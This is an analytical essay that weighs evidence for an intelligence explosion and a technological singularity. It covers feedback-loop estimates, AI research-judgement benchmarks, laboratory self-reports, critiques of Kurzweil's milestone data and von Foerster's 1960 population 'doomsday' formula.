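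The article's objection to the literal reading is correct, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In one of the article's own examples, water circling a drain, a simple formula gives the water infinite speed at the centre. The water never reaches that speed, although it does speed up on its way in. Similarly, a hyperbolic curve for machine intelligence must fail before it reaches infinity, but machines might far surpass people before it does. The article dismisses this position as an attempt to have it both ways, and says that anyone who holds it must choose between the literal and metaphorical readings. But a metaphorical name can have an exact meaning, as "black hole" does in physics.

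On the metaphorical horn of the trilemma, the data do fit several futures, because exponential and logistic curves look alike in their early years. This is normal for an untested hypothesis, and better data could distinguish between them. The third horn is a problem only if nobody can replace the vague word with a clear one. Cunningham and colleagues did so for the related term "recursive self-improvement". They found that some people applied it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement and others only to fully automated research, so they based their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, which they could define by an inequality. The trilemma is a good reason to stop arguing about the word "singularity", but it does not count against Good's mechanism.

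### Do improvements get harder too quickly?

Thorstad's main argument concerns steps 3 and 4. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect intelligence to then keep growing rapidly through several orders of magnitude, as the hypothesis requires. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

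Thorstad's first argument is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad attributes the decline to the problems rather than the researchers, so he expects machines to face the same difficulty.

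He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Finally, he points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

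Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves had raised a related objection in MIT's *Technology Review* in 2011. They predicted a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, so understanding advances ever more slowly. They thought that human-level software would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. Kurzweil answered that the genome contains the brain's design and is small enough to limit how complex the brain can be.

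Neither side foresaw that engineers would build today's most capable systems by training large neural networks on data, without a detailed theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong about what the software would require. Their more general point, that each advance takes more effort than the last, does not depend on their claims about the brain and is much the same as Thorstad's.

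Thorstad shows that ideas get harder to find, but this does not rule out an explosion, because research effort could grow faster than the difficulty. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on schedule despite the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra effort. Suppose each doubling of AI's performance makes the next doubling twice as hard. If it also triples the amount of research the machines can do, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long. If it increases their research by only half, the next doubling takes a third longer.

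His other arguments are also open to reply. A bottleneck that capped the speed-up at tenfold would still allow a decade of progress in a year, so it would limit an explosion without preventing it. The linear gains partly reflect the choice of scale. In chess ratings, for example, every 400-point gain is designed to multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, but the feedback-loop argument requires only a measure of how good AI systems are at improving AI.

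His demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Few technologies have kept growing at a rising percentage rate for long, and a sceptic may fairly ask for measurements before believing that AI will.

### Measuring the exponent

In the growth equation dI/dt = c·I^k, an explosion requires k to be greater than 1. Economists call such an exponent an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. If researchers could raise the level of AI by 1 percent while holding staff and chips fixed, they could measure k as the percentage rise in the speed of improvement.

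They first need a scale for I. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure it rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They then split the feedback into three factors and show that acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

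This product is not k itself, but it passes 1 exactly when k does, as long as new methods do not already produce an explosion without help from AI.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a 2024 estimate, efficiency roughly tripled every year. The staff and chips of leading laboratories also grew about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Across published models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. With these values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

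There is almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so the economists made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had multiplied their productivity by four, which comes to (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent a point. That makes the product about 0.56, well short of 1. The economists think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent a point.

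The conclusion could change with different estimates. Another estimate, from 2026, counts every kind of improvement and puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which the reported 9 percent would exceed. A third estimate, of 2.5-fold growth a year for the main stage of training at the largest scale, raises the threshold to about 18 percent. There are also no public figures on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such spending is now a large part of the total, research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and the return to research is lower.

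The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the economists believe the current value is higher and rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their work leaves the dispute unresolved but narrows it to a few numbers that laboratories could measure and publish.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

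A million digital researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments and other development work used the rest. Step 4 therefore depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, by helping machines choose better ones and so need fewer.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to answer that question using figures on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu looked at how the mix changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. In their baseline analysis, thinking and computing power are good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for useful experiments growing with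 the size of the leading models, the two became complements, and a fixed supply of chips would slow progress. Data from four companies over eleven years are not enough to decide between these results.

Some improvements may also help only in larger training runs. Machines might then discover excellent methods but be unable to benefit from them until more chips were available. Data could run short as well.

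Even a product above 1 would not prove an explosion was under way, because the factors can change. Suppose AI systems become very good at making code run faster but no better at inventing new kinds of model. Progress would accelerate, then slow as the code approached its maximum speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also consider it more likely that AI will accelerate in areas where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, before it accelerates across the economy. The start of a spurt would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

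### AI systems that choose experiments

Many tests measure how well AI systems write code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well they decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result, which is closer to a researcher's judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers.

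In each trial, the AI system described experiments in words. A second system, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. Each trial was limited to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

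The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5) after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This is good evidence for step 1, at least for one part of a researcher's work, but weaker evidence of an explosion. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up without additional staff or chips, and the laboratories that built these models were adding both. The speed-up also depends on the measure. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing power used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace in December 2025.

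The tasks were tidier than real research, because models could check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, and forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

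Using their result in one existing model of AI progress raises from 51 to 88 percent the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would produce a runaway. It also moves the median date for superintelligence from 2030 to 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn describe this as a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

They also applied the figures to the economists' condition. If AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range of values. If a third of the budget still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Laboratories today probably spend more than that on experiments, so the result depends heavily on full automation.

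### What the laboratories report about themselves

A benchmark cannot show whether a whole company is working faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addressed this question in October 2026 and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, while the rest still needed human work. The company also surveyed twelve senior managers and specialists, and people remained essential in choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

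DeepMind tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only a few months of data, a real acceleration of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The figures are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration. The model Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

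Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different impression in November when he told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have been describing gains that came after the October report, which would fit an effect that is growing quickly. He may also have meant only that AI contributes to the work, which the report accepts. The news coverage gives no measurements to support his statement, and he was speaking as the head of a company competing for customers. The company also had a reason to prefer the report's conclusion, because evidence of acceleration would have made it harder to rate the risk as low. The report is still the better evidence, since it includes numbers that the company can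 update and others can question.

The gap between steps 1 and 2 also appears at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes staff speeding up AI development by delegating a growing share of it to AI systems, but says of machines that design their own successors, "We are not there yet". Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They reported only about a fourfold rise in their productivity, and the economists consider even that too high.

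In a useful test, informed people would expect a particular result. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. Predicting a tripling would therefore be risky in Popper's sense, though a sudden rush of investment could also cause one. The table lists observations that distinguish the effects of the feedback loop from those of growth in money and chips.

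| What to measure by about 2030 | Would count for the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, adjusted for staff and chips | The yearly percentage rate keeps rising | The rate stays flat or falls although AI does most of the research |
| Research gained per point of capability, in controlled trials | More than about 15 percent, and rising | Well below 15 percent, with no upward trend |
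| Share of research work that still needs people | It falls towards zero and progress speeds up | It falls towards zero and progress does not speed up |
| Progress at a laboratory whose supply of chips stops growing | It continues to accelerate | It slows soon afterwards |
| Final results on research tasks with a fixed budget | They double faster than every 14 months, and original methods appear | The pace is unchanged, and gains come only from tuning known methods |

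## How good are the milestone data behind Kurzweil's curve?

The accelerating-change argument starts from the claim that progress has been speeding up for a very long time. Kurzweil's graph covering the longest period, "Countdown to Singularity", runs from the early history of the universe to the Internet. Each point is a milestone, such as the first mammals or the invention of agriculture. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. In the best-known version, both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking from billions of years to decades.

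### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil did not compile the milestones himself. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found three versions of the graph in Kurzweil's book and traced one of them to dates that Theodore Modis published in two articles, in 2002 and 2003. Korotayev could not identify the source of another version, but Modis says all the milestones came from his two articles.

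In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected lists of major events in the history of the universe and of life to measure how the universe's complexity had grown. The lists came from Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer and various other books and websites. Modis warned that the lists might suffer from "numerical uncertainties and personal biases".

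Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes how he merged the lists, which contained 302 events in total. He counted the events in each of a series of logarithmic time intervals, looked for clusters, and turned each cluster into one "canonical" milestone with an average date. This gave him 28 milestones, and Kurzweil used 27 of them, leaving out the Big Bang.

The averaging produced some odd dates. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, but it appears at 55 million because Modis averaged it with other events, including the first primates. The milestone at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, with the first reptiles, which came about 200 million years later. But the 225 years before 2000 have four separate milestones.

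Modis turned dates into a measure of change by defining a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, which makes the change a constant divided by that time. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years therefore counts as bringing twice as much change as one followed by a gap of 100. He had no separate measurement of change, so the result depends entirely on which events are on the list and on treating the first multicellular life as no more important than the Internet.

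### What Modis disclosed

In *The Singularity Myth*, published after Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) described the data's weaknesses. He had tried to find independent lists but "did not succeed very well". Boyer had sent his list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both were heavily biased by the other twelve lists, which he already had in front of him. One of those twelve was a class assignment posted on the Internet by a biology professor, and it had since disappeared. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. The others mostly came from specialists who covered their own field in detail and left out the rest.

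According to Modis, Kurzweil did not check the data or estimate their uncertainty, and he made the problem worse. Modis had published an average of thirteen of the lists in his second article. Kurzweil added this average to the fourteen lists and presented the result as evidence from fifteen independent sources. The average added no new information, and it was bound to agree with the lists it was calculated from.

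Modis's own records also contain inconsistencies. His 2012 chapter describes the collection as thirteen independent timelines on one page and says on the next that only twelve out of fifteen were independent. Korotayev noticed that the 2003 article dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago, while the 2002 paper gives 11,000, and attributed the difference to a misprint. The wrong date appears again in the appendix to the 2012 chapter, where agriculture and techniques for starting fire are swapped. The mistake does not affect the graph, which uses the dates but not the events assigned to them.

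These disclosures show that the claim of fifteen independent sources is false, but the straight line might still appear with better lists, and some evidence suggests it would.

### R² and the "knee"

Modis also objected to Kurzweil's use of R², which Kurzweil printed beside the exponential curves in his book. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a curve accounts for, with 1 meaning all of it. Modis pointed out that the points on a steep line correlate perfectly with those on a nearly flat one, although either line would describe the other very badly. This example is a little unfair, because fitting a line to data in the usual way gets the slope about right. But he is correct that a high R² does not show that a curve has the right shape. For example, a straight line fitted to the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 has an R² of 0.95.

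Kurzweil fitted an exponential to US economic output and got an R² close to 1. Modis preferred chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the curve and the data, so a lower score is better. He found a chi-square of 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for a logistic curve. The logistic has some advantage because it has an extra adjustable number, but there was a large difference between the two fits that R² did not show.

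Kurzweil also wrote that technology was near the "knee" of its exponential curve, the stage where growth begins to look explosive. An exponential has no such stage, since it always grows by the same percentage. Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph with a vertical axis up to 1,000, it seems to take off around year 7. On a graph that goes up to a million, it still looks flat at year 7 and seems to take off around year 17. Both bends come about three doublings before the curve reaches the top of the graph, so anyone who draws an exponential up to the present will see a knee in the recent past.

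After making this point, Modis used the knee himself, in estimates that are no more rigorous than what he was criticising. He placed a knee by eye on the curves for American oil production, world population and Moore's law, to estimate how much growth remains after it. His estimate was less than a hundredfold in 2006 and at most fourteenfold by 2012. For Moore's law, he had assumed the ceiling in advance.

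### The replies

Springer printed short replies from Kurzweil and Vinge with Modis's chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Kurzweil complained that Modis had borrowed the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's book. He wrote that a single technology does follow an S-curve, but that another takes over when it slows down, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially. He dismissed Modis's examples of levelling off, which included car accidents and AIDS deaths, saying that the law of accelerating returns is about information technologies.

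Modis answered this in the chapter by arguing that a series of S-curves tends to form a larger S-curve that also levels off. He and Kurzweil therefore disagree about whether a trend will continue. Kurzweil did not respond to the criticism of the milestone data, including the criticism of the fifteenth source. His defence also makes the milestones less useful to him, because if the law covers only the price and capacity of information technologies, milestones such as the first flowering plants are not evidence for it.

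Vinge was impressed by the scale of Modis's analysis but admitted to having only "intuition and hope" about trends on that scale. His version of the Singularity depends on superhuman intelligence, so it would not be weakened by bad milestone data.

### How to get a straight line from any list

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post on Modis's data, shows that the way people make lists could produce the whole pattern even if all the lists were independent and every date was exact.

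Someone who wants to cover billions of years and still include recent events needs a timeline that zooms in towards the present. A logarithmic timeline does this by giving the same amount of space to the period from 10 to 100 years ago as to the period from 100 to 1,000 years ago. Suppose the list-maker spaces events evenly along it. Each event is then a fixed number of times older than the next. Call this number r, and let t be the age of an event in years. The next event has an age of t/r, so

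gap = t − t/r = t × (1 − 1/r)

The gap is always the same fraction of the event's age. Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(t) + log(1 − 1/r)

which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The table works this out for five invented events with r = 5. One list-maker is writing in 2000 and the other in 1500.

| Age of event (years) | Date, for someone writing in 2000 | Date, for someone writing in 1500 | Gap to next event (years) | Gap as a share of age |
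|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3000 BC | 3500 BC | 4,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 500 | 800 | 80% |
| 200 | 1800 | 1300 | 160 | 80% |
| 40 | 1960 | 1460 | 32 | 80% |
| 8 | 1992 | 1492 | – | – |

Both people get the same points and the same straight line. If they continue the pattern, the next event comes 1.6 years before the time of writing, the one after that comes about four months before it, and infinitely many more follow before the time of writing is reached. Each person therefore finds that history is converging on the year in which they are writing, 2000 for one and 1500 for the other. The dates don't correspond to real events, so the acceleration comes entirely from their spacing.

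Kurzweil's 27 milestones are close to this pattern, with r at about 2. If 2000 is the present, the median gap is 51 percent of the milestone's age, and 25 of the 26 gaps are between 34 and 75 percent. Modis's way of merging the lists would have pushed the milestones towards even spacing on a logarithmic scale. He looked for clusters in logarithmic intervals, so he could combine events 200 million years apart in the distant past but treat twentieth-century events 50 years apart as separate milestones.

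### How the present looks from other dates

The journalist Kevin Drum found the same problem in 2005, although he agreed with Kurzweil that genuinely intelligent machines were coming. He noticed that the graph stopped about thirty years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

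Kurzweil answered by email that "it is not valid to extend the line". A logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future, and he had used it only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He said that extending a trend requires an ordinary time axis and a check that the growth will not run into a limit. He is right about the axis, but Drum had extended the line only as far as the present. A pattern that holds for billions of years and breaks down in the last thirty needs an explanation. Even spacing provides an easy one, since nobody compiling a list that starts with the Milky Way would include two milestones a week apart. Kurzweil's answer also means that this graph cannot support a forecast of 2045 or any other date.

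Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's version in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He argued that if someone had drawn the graph in 1800, it would have shown the Singularity happening then. Kelly did not produce a list from 1800, so this is a prediction about what old lists would look like.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a reason why people would space events this way. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* presents his own list of events, in which the time remaining until 2040 halves at each step. The list starts when modern humans began to spread from Africa across the world, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, and reaches the first commercial computers and spacecraft one lifetime before 2040. He allowed an error of about 10 percent in each date, but some entries are looser. The entry for about 1400 covers both the Mongol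 Empire at its largest, in the late thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

Schmidhuber then advised readers to treat the list with caution. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence, so he might have noticed only the patterns that suited him. He imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on the printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation some 24 years after that. By halving the gap each time, this historian would expect history to converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. A history book would then give as much space to the period from two to four lifetimes ago as to the period from four to eight, which are equally long on a logarithmic timeline. In an updated version of the paper,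 Schmidhuber (2012) asked again whether memory explains the pattern and still left the question open.

Modis had the same doubt about his own data. At the end of his 2012 chapter, "playing the devil's advocate", he recalled someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that if events seem less important simply because they happened longer ago, this would be enough to explain the pattern of his milestones.

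A list of milestones can also show progress slowing down. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher born in 1956, compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann thought he had seen much less change, mainly in information technology and contraception. One reader wrote that he had shared this impression until he listed dozens of developments since about 1957, from heart pacemakers to container shipping. Nordmann's comparison is not good evidence of a slowdown, and Kurzweil's graph is not good evidence of acceleration, because both depend on what the author considered important.

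### Korotayev's equation

The best case for taking the milestones seriously comes from Korotayev, who works on "Big History", the study of the universe, life and humanity as one continuous history. He says he had serious doubts about the choice of milestones and their dates, but changed his mind after finding that a simple equation fits two very different lists.

Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing 1 by the number of years. A gap of 50 years, for example, is a rate of 0.02 milestones per year. He then looked for the curve that best fitted the rates in Kurzweil's version of Modis's list. The result was

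y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the rate and t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years at the time of Christ and about one per century in the 1820s. Its R² is 0.9989. The growth is hyperbolic and becomes infinite in 2029, although Kurzweil had called it exponential. Korotayev is right about this, since the rate of milestones took billions of years to double at the beginning of the list and only about a century near the end.

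The other list comes from Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, who compiled it at about the same time as Modis but without knowing of his work. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions" between the origin of life and the collapse of the communist bloc. The two lists share no sources, and most of Panov's were in Russian. When Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to Panov's list, he got a constant of 1.886 instead of 2.054, a date of 2027 instead of 2029, and an R² of 0.9991. He was also struck by the curve's resemblance to a 1960 formula for world population. He concluded that evolution on Earth has followed a simple law for about four billion years.

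Korotayev does not expect an explosion in 2029, however. World population followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s, when its growth began to slow, decades before the formula would have become infinite. He expects the pace of evolution as a whole to do the same and thinks the slowdown has already begun. On this reading, the equation describes the past well but marks a turning point, which counts against Kurzweil's forecast.

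### A law or an artefact?

Events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline produce the same equation. If each event is r times as old as the next, the gap after an event of age t is t × (1 − 1/r), so the rate is a constant divided by t. For r = 1.95, close to the spacing in Modis's list, the constant is 2.05. An R² of 0.999 therefore does not favour a law over the artefact, because both produce a hyperbola.

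In its simplest form, the artefact puts the singularity at the time of writing, which is 2000 for Modis's list, while Korotayev found 2029. The data barely distinguish between these dates. Replacing 2029 with 2000 and refitting the constant lowers R² only from 0.9989 to 0.9986. The gaps range from 45 years to six billion, so moving the date by 29 years affects only the last few points. R² is a weak test over such a range. It would still be about 0.985 if every gap were either double or half the length that the formula gives.

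Other calculations have tended to give dates close to when they were made. Panov's own method, which he presented in 2003, put the singularity in 2004. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, got 1981 in a paper published in 2001. In 1909 Henry Adams got both 1921 and 2025.

Korotayev finds the agreement between Modis and Panov especially impressive because their lists are so different. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. But this mismatch may instead be a reason for doubt, because if the timing of major events follows a law, two careful people should mostly pick the same events. Modis and Panov picked different events with the same spacing, as one would expect if the spacing came from a habit they shared. Using different sources would not prevent this, because both were looking back from about 2000.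 Still, progress may really have accelerated, and each of them may have taken a different sample of it.

Waiting for new milestones will not settle the matter without a rule for what counts as one. Taken literally, Korotayev's formula implies about five milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found none after the Internet, but *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) added AI as one of comparable importance. Someone else could add smartphones, gene editing and messenger-RNA vaccines. Anyone can find the number they expect, and Korotayev could attribute a low number to the slowdown.

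Old lists would make a better test. Under Korotayev's formula, fewer than one milestone should fall in the eighteenth century, so an unbiased author writing in 1800 would have listed few recent events, and the points on the graph would bend away from the straight line. If the curve is an artefact of bias towards recent events, an author in 1800 would have listed events about 100, 50 and 25 years earlier, and the line would run straight to 1800. Historians could collect world chronologies from 1700, 1800 and 1900 and fit a singularity date to each. Dates that all fell near 2029 would be strong evidence for a law, while dates that shifted with the year of writing would leave little support for one.

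Another test is to look at a span of time far from the present. Geologists divide the time from 539 to 66 million years ago into nine periods, largely according to changes in fossils. Under Korotayev's formula, the gaps between milestones should shrink about eightfold over this time. But the first three geological periods last 40 million years on average and the last three 62 million. Only the periods since then get shorter, at 43 million years, 20 million and, for the current one, 2.6 million so far. Geologists chose these boundaries to date rocks, not to measure progress, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if people divide time more finely closer to the present.

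A researcher could also write down a rule for what counts as a milestone and have people who have not heard of the hypothesis apply it to every period. It would be hard to write one rule that works for both bacteria and steam engines. It would be easier to drop milestones and use a quantity measured in the same units in every century, so that nobody has to decide which events matter.

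## Do records of population and economic output point to a singularity?

Historians can count population in the same units in every century, and it was the basis of a singularity forecast whose date has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

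### A forecast for 13 November 2026

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that humans might do the opposite. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster than a smaller one. The three collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

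N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before the predicted date halves. That date had a margin of error of five and a half years, so naming a day was a joke. The day chosen was von Foerster's birthday, according to a profile from the university's alumni association (UIAA's *Ingenious*, 2020). The formula fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7 percent.

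| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

World population stayed above the formula's figure for more than thirty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it began to fall behind in about 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's rate earlier. Population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, when the formula required a rate above 2 percent and rising. Because population was already ahead of the formula, the total didn't reveal this for a while, so anyone checking a hyperbola should look at the growth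 rate as well as the total.

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With the date moved to 2032, the latest year in the range, the formula still gives about 25 billion people for the start of 2025. The forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before, but that does not excuse the error, because the same condition would excuse any failed extrapolation.

Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady, which meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly below half that level, according to IBTimes UK. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Head Topics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* reports.

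### More people, more ideas

The engineers only sketched why a large population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a three-part mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

1. Output depends on technology, labour and land. Land is fixed, so if technology stands still, extra people make everyone poorer.
2. Population grows until income per person falls back to a level at which families just replace themselves. This is Thomas Malthus's theory of population. It means that better technology leads to more people and leaves them no richer.
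3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas.

In symbols, let A be the level of technology, p the population and α the exponent on labour, so that output is A·p^α and income per person is A·p^(α−1). Holding income constant means that population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person, then

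growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α)

If the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, the population follows a hyperbola. Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. For 1800, when the population was 900 million, this rule gives growth of 0.47 percent a year, and the actual rate over the next fifty years was 0.58 percent. For 1980, when the population was 4.45 billion, it gives 2.3 percent, and the actual rate was 1.8 percent.

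Kremer also compared regions that had no technological contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. There are few such regions, but this evidence is useful because it does not depend on the shape of a curve.

His model also explains why the acceleration ended. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep incomes down. At some point it cannot grow fast enough, and incomes rise. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Extra output then no longer produces extra people, so the acceleration stops. Kremer knew about the slowdown when he wrote, so by Lakatos's standard he was accommodating a known fact, although economists had other evidence that richer families have fewer children.

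In one version of the model, where new ideas become harder to find, the growth rate of technology eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of population. If population stops growing, technological progress fades. So the mechanism that best explains the past acceleration predicts a slowdown this century, unless something other than people starts producing ideas.

In *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) proposed that AI could do this by turning money into researchers. A child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, but a company can buy chips and run more AI workers on them within months. If those workers could do everything people do in research and production, more output would again lead to more workers, more ideas and more output. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient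 Giving, examines whether the world economy could then grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times its present rate. It quotes a colleague's estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI will have this effect by 2050.

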